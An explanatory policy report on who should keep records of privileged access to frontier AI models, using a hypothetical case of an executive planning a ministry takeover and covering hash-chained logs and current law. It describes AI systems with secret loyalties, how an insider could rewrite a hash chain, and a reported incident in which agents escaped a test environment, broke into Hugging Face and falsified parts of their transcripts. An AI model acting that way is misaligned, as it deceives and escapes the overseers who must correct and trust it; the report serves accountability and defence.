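# Who should hold the records of privileged access to frontier AI models

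## What are records of privileged access, and why does it matter who keeps them?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Most users reach one through an app or a paid programming interface. They get a version that the developer has trained to refuse certain requests, and the developer usually monitors how they use it. They have no access to the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves.

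Privileged access is access the public does not have to unreleased models, versions without safeguards, model weights, or the controls over training and monitoring. A few people inside AI companies and governments have it. An access log records who used or changed a model, when, and with what authority. Fuller logs also contain users' questions and the model's answers. The custodian is the person or body that stores the log and is responsible for preserving it.

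Who keeps the access log matters most when it might incriminate someone powerful, such as a person suspected of using a frontier model to prepare a power grab. A power grab is an attempt by a person or small group to take or keep control of a state or comparable institution by illegitimate means. The log may be investigators' main evidence, and the suspect may be well placed to edit it, withhold it or order its destruction.

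### What privileged access allows

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use "privileged access" more narrowly, to mean access inside a company before a model's public release. The whole staff may have this access, or only selected teams or the leadership. They also count AI systems as users, since a developer can use one model to help build the next. When fewer people have access, fewer can notice something odd, and where only the leadership has it, they expect little or no meaningful oversight. They had little public evidence about company practice, so they mostly describe possible arrangements. But internal use can go on for a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

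Insiders may also work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and which researchers commonly use in experiments. They may also be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything a user types. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee with that power could tell the system to always act in the employee's own interest.

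An executive order gives parts of the US government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a post from Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest account of the danger. Forethought published it in April 2025. It starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders. Any of these people may refuse, as several South Korean commanders did during a constitutional crisis in 2024. An AI workforce trained to obey one leader would remove that check, most dangerously in an army that has replaced soldiers with autonomous weapons.

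AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. In a scenario Forethought describes, a chief executive replaces human developers with obedient AI systems and orders them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and eventually these systems run military equipment. In April 2025, this would have taken a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably have noticed. The worry is that once research is automated, AI systems could do this work with no human colleagues there to notice.

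Exclusive access is the remaining risk factor, and it is a risk even if the army uses no AI. If a few executives or officials have much better capabilities in strategy, hacking or weapons design than everyone else, they can use them to plan a conventional coup or gradually dismantle checks on their power.

All this assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields, well beyond the models of early 2025. Nobody knows how likely an AI-enabled coup is. Davidson, in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), put the chance of one in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up". For record-keeping, how a coup would happen matters more than how likely it is. Someone would have to alter a model to insert a loyalty, or use an unrestricted model to plan the coup. If an access log is kept, either act should leave entries in it.

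Forethought recommends that developers systematically log internal use and review the logs afterwards, alongside each user's role and duties. Live monitoring is not enough because much of the relevant conduct looks innocent in a single session. Lobbying is legal, for example, and finding a software flaw is the first step towards either fixing or exploiting it. A pattern may emerge only over many sessions. Developers could also restrict models without safeguards to an interface that logs every use, or require several people to approve access to them.

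The same report treats senior executives as the most serious insider threat, because they may already have the permissions they need or can demand them. Security therefore has to protect against them too. The report also calls for wide sharing of information about who uses AI, for what, and with how much computing power. Where publishing this information would be dangerous, the recipients should still include many of the developer's employees, executive branch officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors.

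Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. But it argues that many people who seize power are opportunists, who act when they see an easy chance. A log they don't control gives them a reason to hesitate.

The report recommends that several trusted parties receive the logs, but it does not settle who should hold them. Davidson told AXRP that the recommendations were very high-level and that the structure of the transparency requirements still needed working out. Legislators from every party would keep secrets very differently from an independent auditor, and letting all of them read everything has its own problems.

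### Eleven nights

A hypothetical case makes the choices easier to compare. Over eleven nights, someone with senior credentials uses an unreleased frontier model without safeguards to plan the takeover of a country's interior ministry, which commands the police. At first the user asks questions a law student might ask, about which officials may sign orders when the minister is absent and how a deputy takes office. By the middle of the second week, the user is drafting letters of appointment and ranking officials by how likely they are to object. On the last night, the model produces a timetable. Some weeks later, someone becomes suspicious, and investigators ask for the log.

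What they find depends on what the developer chose to record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives a short list of core fields for any event in a model's lifecycle. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) adds fields from compliance practice, including the human who authorised an action and the result of any policy check. It also stresses that software should write the record when the event happens, not reconstruct it later. An entry from the first night, using fields from both lists, might look like this.

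| Field | Invented value | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Event number | 2 | Fixes the order of events; a missing number points to a gap |
| Time | 3 March, 01:52:07 UTC | Can be compared with door and phone records |
| System | Internal research interface | Shows the route to the model |
| Account | exec-07, with hardware key | Identifies the credentials, though not the person at the keyboard |
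| Authority | Standing executive exemption, no second approver | Shows who allowed the access, and on what terms |
| Event type | Question and answer | Separates use of the model from changes to it |
| Model | Unreleased, version without safeguards | Shows what the user could get it to do |
| Policy check | None; switched off for this account | Leads to whoever switched it off |
| Details | Asks who may sign orders in the minister's absence | Shows purpose, if the log keeps content |
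| Previous hash | 7c1e | Ties the entry to the one before |
| Own hash | b40a | Exposes later changes to this entry |
| Signature | Logging server's digital signature | Shows which machine wrote the entry |

The account field in a log can show that the question came from the exec-07 account, but only other evidence can establish whether the executive, an assistant, or a thief with a stolen key typed it.

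### How outsiders can detect an edited log

The last rows of the table make the log tamper-evident, so that someone can detect a later change or deletion even if nobody could prevent it. They rely on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct another text that produces the same string. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard hash function whose output is usually written as 64 characters.

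In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's contents together with the hash of the entry before. The first entry has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues give it a fixed starting word, GENESIS. With H for the hash function, three entries work out as:

h₁ = H(entry 1, GENESIS)
h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)
h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

Suppose the developer opens a new log for this model, and the log receives three entries on the first night. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

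| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exec-07 opens the model | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | exec-07 asks who may sign for the minister | 7c1e | b40a |
| 3 | exec-07 closes the session | b40a | 19df |

Suppose someone rewrites entry 2 as a request for a sales summary. Anyone who recomputes its hash will get, say, 5d22 instead of the recorded b40a and see that the entry was changed. A more careful editor would also replace b40a with 5d22, both in entry 2 and in the "previous hash" column of entry 3, then update entry 3's own hash to 8e07. The whole chain would be consistent again, so an auditor who has only the log would find nothing wrong.

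The software described in *BioFirewall* (2026), which screens AI-assisted genome design, has this weakness. The paper acknowledges that one administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it, and can therefore cut the log short or rewrite it and recompute the chain. Adding a secret key to the calculation stops an intruder who can write to the log but lacks the key, though it does little against an executive who can order an engineer to hand the key over.

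The remedy is to give the latest hash to outsiders. If the developer sent 19df to a newspaper, a court and a rival company on the morning after the first night, the careful editor can't pass off the altered chain as the original, because it ends in 8e07 and nobody can recall the copies of 19df. The developer should also send the number of entries. The first two entries of a valid chain also form a valid chain, so deleting entry 3 leaves a log that only looks shorter. An outsider who has the count can ask for the hash at position 3, however long the log has since become. The newspaper learns nothing about the minister from any of this, because nobody can work backwards from a hash to a well-filled entry.

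An insider can still rewrite any entries added to the log since it was last published. That means one night's entries if the developer publishes every morning, but possibly all eleven nights' entries if it publishes monthly.

This method only detects changes. Comparing the log with the newspaper can prove that someone altered it, but can't show what entry 2 used to contain. Restoring deleted records requires someone to hold another copy. The method also can't reveal use that no one ever logged. Forethought expects that chief executives might demand unrestricted, unmonitored access on grounds of productivity or legal liability, and a person with a copy of the weights could run the model on other machines with no logging at all. Electricity and computing records might suggest that a model was running at an hour for which the log is blank, but the conversation couldn't be recovered from them.

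### Four powers inside one phrase

To say that someone "holds the records" runs together four powers that different people can have.

Storing a copy of the log is the most basic power. Whoever has the only copy can lose or destroy it, but may be unable to read it if it is encrypted. Holding the decryption key is a separate power. The key is useless without access to a copy, but losing it makes an encrypted log unreadable. A third power is deciding who may read the log, which could belong to a judge who has neither a copy nor the key. Somebody also needs a duty to preserve the log, backed by a penalty. Otherwise, a custodian can let it expire on a routine schedule without breaking any promise. Current law imposes such duties only in some cases.

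Computer security has long divided powers in this way, on a modest scale. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites US federal security controls that call for separating duties and protecting audit records against unauthorised modification and deletion. Those controls can work well when the suspect is an administrator whose superiors want the truth, but they are much weaker when the suspect is the superior, who can easily recombine duties that are separated only within one organisation. That is the case for placing some of the powers outside the organisation.

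### The candidates and the tests

Four custodians are worth comparing. The developer already has the data and the staff who understand it. A government regulator would bring legal authority. An independent auditor would, in principle, answer to neither the developer nor the regulator. In split-key escrow, several parties hold shares of the key to an encrypted log, and none can read it alone. The number of shares needed to open the log is called the threshold, written *t* of *n*. Ojewale and colleagues mention a ledger run by a neutral party as one way to store records from several organisations, but they leave open who should control access to logs and how long to keep them.

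Each candidate custodian has to be tested against four dangers. The first is collusion, which is secret cooperation between the custodian and the people whose conduct the log records. The second is state coercion, in which a government uses law, contracts or force to make a custodian disclose, withhold or destroy records. The third is leaks, which are a serious danger because a complete log is itself worth stealing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that such a log may contain whole tasks, the model's intermediate reasoning, personal data and details of users' credentials. In the invented case, it would also contain a finished plan for taking over a ministry.

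Usefulness to investigators can conflict with the other three tests. Ojewale and colleagues advise keeping as little personal content as possible and preferring metadata, such as times and account names, to raw text. That is sensible for a bank's chatbot, but for the eleven nights it would show investigators only that a senior executive had worked late, with nothing about the ministry. A custodian can also pass the other three tests by restricting access to the log so tightly that nobody can open it in time to use it.

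How each custodian performs depends on who used the privileged access, so the case has four versions. If the user was one of the developer's leaders, the people who run the logging system work for the suspect, who may only have to tell them to collude. If the user was acting for the head of government, the suspect commands the regulator and can pressure the developer. The transcripts may not even exist, because government contracts, as Forethought notes, often require zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no record of what the customer asked or what the model answered.

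If a foreign intelligence service stole the credentials, exec-07 may be innocent, and the developer and the government both have good reason to want the truth. But the thieves might come back for the log, either to erase evidence of what they did or to read everyone else's sessions. The hardest case is if the company and the government planned the takeover together. The executive supplied the model, officials supplied the knowledge of the ministry, and each can confirm the other's story. Investigators would then need a copy of the log that neither of them controls and a key that neither can withhold.

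## What does present law say about who keeps these records?

None of the AI laws that the European Union, California and New York have passed names an outside custodian for a frontier developer's access log. The two American laws don't require the developer to keep a log. The EU requires logs only for certain kinds of AI system, and it leaves them with the companies that build or use those systems.

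Investigators who wanted the log of the eleven nights would therefore depend on whatever the developer had chosen to record. They could use a subpoena or search warrant to obtain an existing log, and general laws against destroying evidence may deter someone from deleting it, but none of these requires anyone to create one. Legislators have written custody rules for other records, including federal documents and the books of securities firms.

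### The EU's logging duty

The EU AI Act has the most explicit rule. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which are those intended for uses the Act lists, such as hiring or remote biometric identification, and those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot dangerous situations, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it operates. The article prescribes particular fields only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The rule starts to apply on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

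Under Article 19, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, keeps the logs under its control. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, says Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to keep logs for at least six months. Under Article 21, a national authority can demand the provider's logs if it gives its reasons. Six months would be long enough for the invented case, in which someone becomes suspicious within weeks, but if a plot took a year to prepare, the earliest entries could be deleted before it was carried out.

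The executive's sessions would probably fall outside Article 12 anyway, because it covers only high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider intended. An internal research interface to a general-purpose model isn't intended for any of the listed high-risk purposes, and the executive's use of it doesn't change that.

The Act's logging rule can cover internal use, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. A developer that built a hiring tool for its own staff would therefore have to log it. Developers' duties for general-purpose models, however, generally begin when they place a model on the EU market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that these duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential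 to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Whether this exemption would cover using a model to plan a takeover is debatable, but it concerns only the duties for general-purpose models, which do not include Article 12's logging rule.

A log that meets current practice might still omit something investigators need. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging methods typically record inputs, outputs, times and model versions, but miss failures of delegation and human oversight. In the invented case, such a log might include the question about the minister's signature but omit the standing exemption that let the executive ask it without a second approver.

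### Reports about internal use

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. It deals with internal use through risk reports, as do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Their guide, from the research institute IAPS, explains how to write one report that would suit all three.

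The guide recommends a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This can happen weeks before the public hears of the model, as when Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The report should describe the safeguards and the remaining risks, and indicators of insider threats should go mainly to regulators in confidence. A regulator might learn from the report that some executives were exempt from monitoring. But the developer writes the report and keeps the conversations on its own servers.

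California's law is less demanding than the guide. SB 53 is now in effect as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage those risks and protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders. The only retention rule in the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the redacted information for five years. These documents describe policies and tests, so a developer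 could keep all of them and still have no record of who used the model.

The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, including the five-year rule. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. An earlier version, also published by the New York State Senate, was stricter about documents and would have made developers keep a full copy of their safety protocol, with the date of every revision, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The new office may consider additional reporting requirements, but it is less clear whether it could use that power to make developers keep access logs.

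### Why the eleven nights would not count as an incident

Both states also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The term covers unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

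A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The eleven nights would not qualify, because a person directed the model throughout and it did exactly what that person asked. A violent takeover might not qualify either, because the plotters would be supervising the model. Both laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government.

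OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, SB 53 was worded too narrowly to require a report of the incident.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explains that under the law's approach, companies design their own risk practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The report warns that California will need to ensure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The problem is worse for privileged access, because SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services a summary but no power to demand the log behind it, which leaves officials little to check the summary against.

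In California and New York, the state attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer fails to submit a required document, misses an incident report, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Neither state's list of violations includes failing to retain the redacted information. A developer could bind itself by promising in its framework to log all internal use and keep the log for five years, since a missing log could then lead to a penalty. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

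California law requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for certain safety staff to raise concerns. Developers must share these reports with their officers and directors every quarter, but not with an officer or director whom the report accuses. No comparable rule keeps an accused executive away from the access log.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. It does not currently require logging. If California added a logging requirement and kept this exception, a zero data retention clause in a federal contract could override the requirement for federal users.

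### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July as H.R. 9925, would have outsiders hold some records, but it contains no rule about access logs. Like the two state laws, it would require developers to keep any information they redact from published documents for at least five years, but they would also have to send the Department of Commerce an unredacted copy. Its other retention rules cover the work of outside reviewers and vary by type of review.

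A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. The auditor could see the records reasonably needed for the audit, but the developer could forbid copying, note-taking and removing material. An auditor who read the log of the eleven nights might not be allowed to write down the latest hash, and so would have nothing to compare with a version edited later.

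The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess their risk management continuously. Both the developer and the verifier would have to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years, and show them on request to the US Attorney General and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Any part of the access log that a verifier relied on should therefore survive outside the developer, but the rest of the log would not have this protection.

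The bill would let officials fine a developer up to $1 million a day for breaking most of its duties towards the verifier, but not for breaking the duty to keep these materials or the duty to show them to officials. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order compliance, though an order can't restore deleted records. A verifier that failed in its duties would risk losing its licence.

| Instrument | What must someone keep? | Who stores it? | Who may demand it? | What if it is missing? |
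|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging rules | Logs of high-risk systems | Provider and deployer | National authorities | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | Developer | The Act names nobody | No specific fine |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Information redacted from published documents | Developer | The Act names nobody | No specific fine |
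| FRONTIER Act (bill), redactions | Information redacted from published documents | Developer, with an unredacted copy sent to the Under Secretary | Under Secretary | Fine of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), annual audit | Audit report | Developer | Under Secretary and Attorney General | Fine of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), verification | Assessment reports and supporting materials | Developer and verifier | Under Secretary and Attorney General | Court order; verifier may lose its licence |

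The bill would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident by dropping the requirement of death or injury. A developer that discovered someone had altered a model's weights without permission to insert a secret loyalty would then have to report it, but would still not have to report eleven nights of questions through an ordinary interface.

The bill would also limit what states could require, barring them from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A state law that only required developers to keep an access log might survive, but one that required them to deposit it with an independent auditor would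 be easier to challenge.

In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language in the bill on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

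### Federal rules outside Congress

In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Disclosure could help guard against automated research inserting secret loyalties into them. But a company can disclose how it uses AI without keeping a log of each use or giving anyone else a copy.

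The Trump administration has drawn up a framework for releasing new models, which Conner (2026) describes in *The Many Open Questions* as de facto licensing. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and Conner could not establish which models it covers or who is allowed to read it. It may contain rules about access logs, but the public cannot check.

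## What happens when the developer keeps its own records?

Unless a rule sends the access log elsewhere, it stays with the developer, and there are good reasons to leave it there. The log originates on the developer's servers, and the developer's engineers know what the fields mean, which nickname belongs to which unreleased model, and whether a gap at three in the morning is suspicious or a routine restart. Logs may also contain users' private conversations and trade secrets, such as transcripts of a new model's reasoning that can give competitors clues about how the developer trained it. A copy held elsewhere would give thieves a second target and let more people read material they shouldn't see.

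The main objection is that the person behind the eleven nights may run the company.

The best recent test of a developer keeping its own records came in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI held most of the records of what the agents had done and let outsiders read some of them.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and the terms they worked under in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August and published their report on 26 August. METR took no payment, but it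 accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the team read dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had encouraged the behaviour. Everything else was out of scope, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. The scope also excluded the agents' unauthorised message boards during training, which went back to May, and their break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

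The plan was for a single two-day visit. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more when the team asked for broader data. It also handed over 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used to coordinate. On a second visit, the team tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could find the agents behind only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

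OpenAI then invited the team back a third time and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. The transcripts were selected by a simple search whose terms the team knew. This time the team could trace nearly all of the sampled messages. In total they had about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI attested were unredacted. The team learned only on this last visit that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of these transcripts, though all the cases they found were small.

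The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access that METR said in July such an investigation would need, and the team got some of it.

| Access METR asked for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not the unreleased model behind the other 95% |
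| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering most of the activity in the agreed period; most of them arrived on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data | None; how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask staff for each dataset. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the team estimated them from clues in the text, and OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions as a check. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that held it. The team thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited messages but couldn't rule it out.

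The team also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the team delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol made mistakes and often took on the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Since Sol had also taken part in the attack, the team could not rule out that it had misled them. The team warned that this reliance could weaken the investigation, Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*.

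Raw logs are hard for outsiders to understand, which supports part of the case for developer custody. The investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects until their third visit, when they learned that it was an agent's name.

### Who controlled the findings

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The team's private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The company also commented on structure and tone, and the team made some changes in response.

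The investigators had one useful protection. Their report opens with a statement that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. If OpenAI had insisted on removing something important and refused to let the investigators describe the gap, they could have changed the statement to warn readers. These terms were better than those of METR's earlier review (2025) of OpenAI's safety tests for an open-weight model, which METR did under a nondisclosure agreement and could publish only with OpenAI's approval.

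Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI with bringing in respected researchers but object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Wijk and colleagues answer that OpenAI brought them in early, was forthcoming and shared more data when asked, which they call "an excellent precedent". But Cotra has also written that outsiders shouldn't have to rely on companies volunteering access.

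The investigators also admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by knowing that their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in after an incident. They stand by their findings, and there is no sign that they hid anything important, but investigators who depend on future invitations have a reason to be gentle. OpenAI has since announced a programme of "embedded assessors" from outside organisations, though many safety researchers consider it far more limited than the company had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

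### From AI agents to a human suspect

The investigation concerned AI agents that were trying to cheat on a hacking test, not an attempt to take over a government, and no executive was suspected of planning the attack. OpenAI risked embarrassment and lawsuits, but it also had a strong interest in finding out what its models had done. If one of its leaders had been behind the eleven nights, that leader could have been the one deciding whether to invite METR to investigate.

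Incomplete evidence is a problem here too. OpenAI's early transcripts covered less than a third of the activity, though nothing suggests that OpenAI chose them to mislead anyone. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the public would have received an account based on those transcripts. Jackson and Ford quote Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" once they had fuller data. A guilty executive could deliberately hand over a much more misleading set, such as only the records from the first four nights, when the questions still sound like a law student's.

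Wijk and colleagues discovered the shortfall because they could compare the transcripts with a second set of records, the message board. Investigators of the eleven nights could compare the log with door and computing records, but the developer probably holds those too. A count of log entries sent to an outsider each morning would help them more. They would also need exact times, since an estimate that is off by an hour can't show whether the executive was in the building.

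Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigations focused on model behaviour can miss managers' decisions. In a suspected power grab, those decisions would be the main subject. Investigators would want to know who granted exec-07 a standing exemption and who switched off the policy check, but terms like OpenAI's could put both questions out of scope.

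Using the developer's model to read the log could also be riskier, because if the company's leaders had built a secret loyalty into the model, it might leave out the sessions that incriminated them. A person could read the sessions from all eleven nights, but might need AI to find them among everyone else's at the company.

The 7% figure is a poor guide to how much tampering to expect from people. The agents mostly tried to fool an automated scorer and seldom took human investigators into account. An executive would expect human investigators from the start, and might have months to prepare and a staff to help.

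### How courts and agencies reach the logs

Investigators can sometimes seek a developer's records through the courts, without its invitation. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence, and in 2025 they accused OpenAI of destroying some of these logs after the suit began, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times accuses OpenAI of destruction of output log data* (2025).

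On 13 May 2025, Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge handling the copyright dispute, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*). OpenAI continued to store the logs, but it now had a legal duty to preserve them.

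OpenAI objected that the order was sweeping and unprecedented. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025), it argued that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and made the company break its commitment to let them control their data. Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they may have been infringing copyright. The same reasoning applies to records of privileged access, because if users can delete their own entries, those with something to hide have the most reason to do so.

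Wang ended the broad order on 9 October, according to Particle.news' *Judge Ends Broad ChatGPT Log Retention, Keeps Targeted Exceptions in NYT Case*. OpenAI could again delete chats created after 26 September, but it had to keep what it had already saved and keep preserving chats from accounts that the Times flagged. In November, she ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million anonymised logs in full (Law360, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders*, 2025).

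A similar order could protect the log of the eleven nights. The later version, which singled out particular accounts, is the better one to follow, because a judge could order that everything from exec-07 be preserved without covering other users' conversations. Anonymising the log would be less useful here, because investigators of a power grab have to know who asked about the minister's signature, whereas in a copyright case it may not matter who asked the chatbot for an article.

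Timing is the bigger problem. Wang's order came more than 16 months after the Times had sued, and it could only stop future deletions. No order can recover a conversation that was never logged because of a zero data retention contract. The news organisations knew what to ask for because anyone can use ChatGPT, but outsiders may never have heard of the internal interface that exec-07 used. Somebody would have to become suspicious, persuade a court and describe the records well enough for an order to cover them before the developer deleted them.

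Government agencies can demand records without first filing a lawsuit. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later in October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). Nguyen and colleagues note that a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are also looking into the Hugging Face incident.

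Investigators can use testimony to fill gaps in a log. They can question the executive under oath about who else had exec-07's hardware key, and question an engineer about who requested the exemption. But they still depend on the company for the log itself. Its lawyers receive the subpoena, its engineers run the search, and the agency may have no independent way to tell whether they found everything. If the company refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the demand, which gives a suspect more time.

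### When the suspect runs the company

A developer could try to protect the log from its own leaders, for example with write-once storage, which prevents anyone from changing or deleting an entry before a set date. A hash chain can only expose tampering, but write-once storage also keeps the original text. If every entry went straight into it, nobody could rewrite the question about the minister as a request for a sales summary before that date.

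But it protects only the entries that reach it. An executive could have someone switch off logging for an account before the first night, just as someone had already switched off exec-07's policy check. The executive could also set a short retention period and wait for the entries to expire. And since the company controls the machines, its leaders could have the disks destroyed.

The developer could also have separate administrators run the models and the log, and give neither group access to the other's systems. An executive who wanted entries deleted would then need help from someone on the logging team, who might refuse or report the request. An obviously improper order, such as deleting everything from exec-07 in March, is the easiest to refuse. An order to shorten the retention period to save money, or to retire an old storage system, could remove the same entries but looks like ordinary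 management. If AI agents ran the storage, there might be no employee to object.

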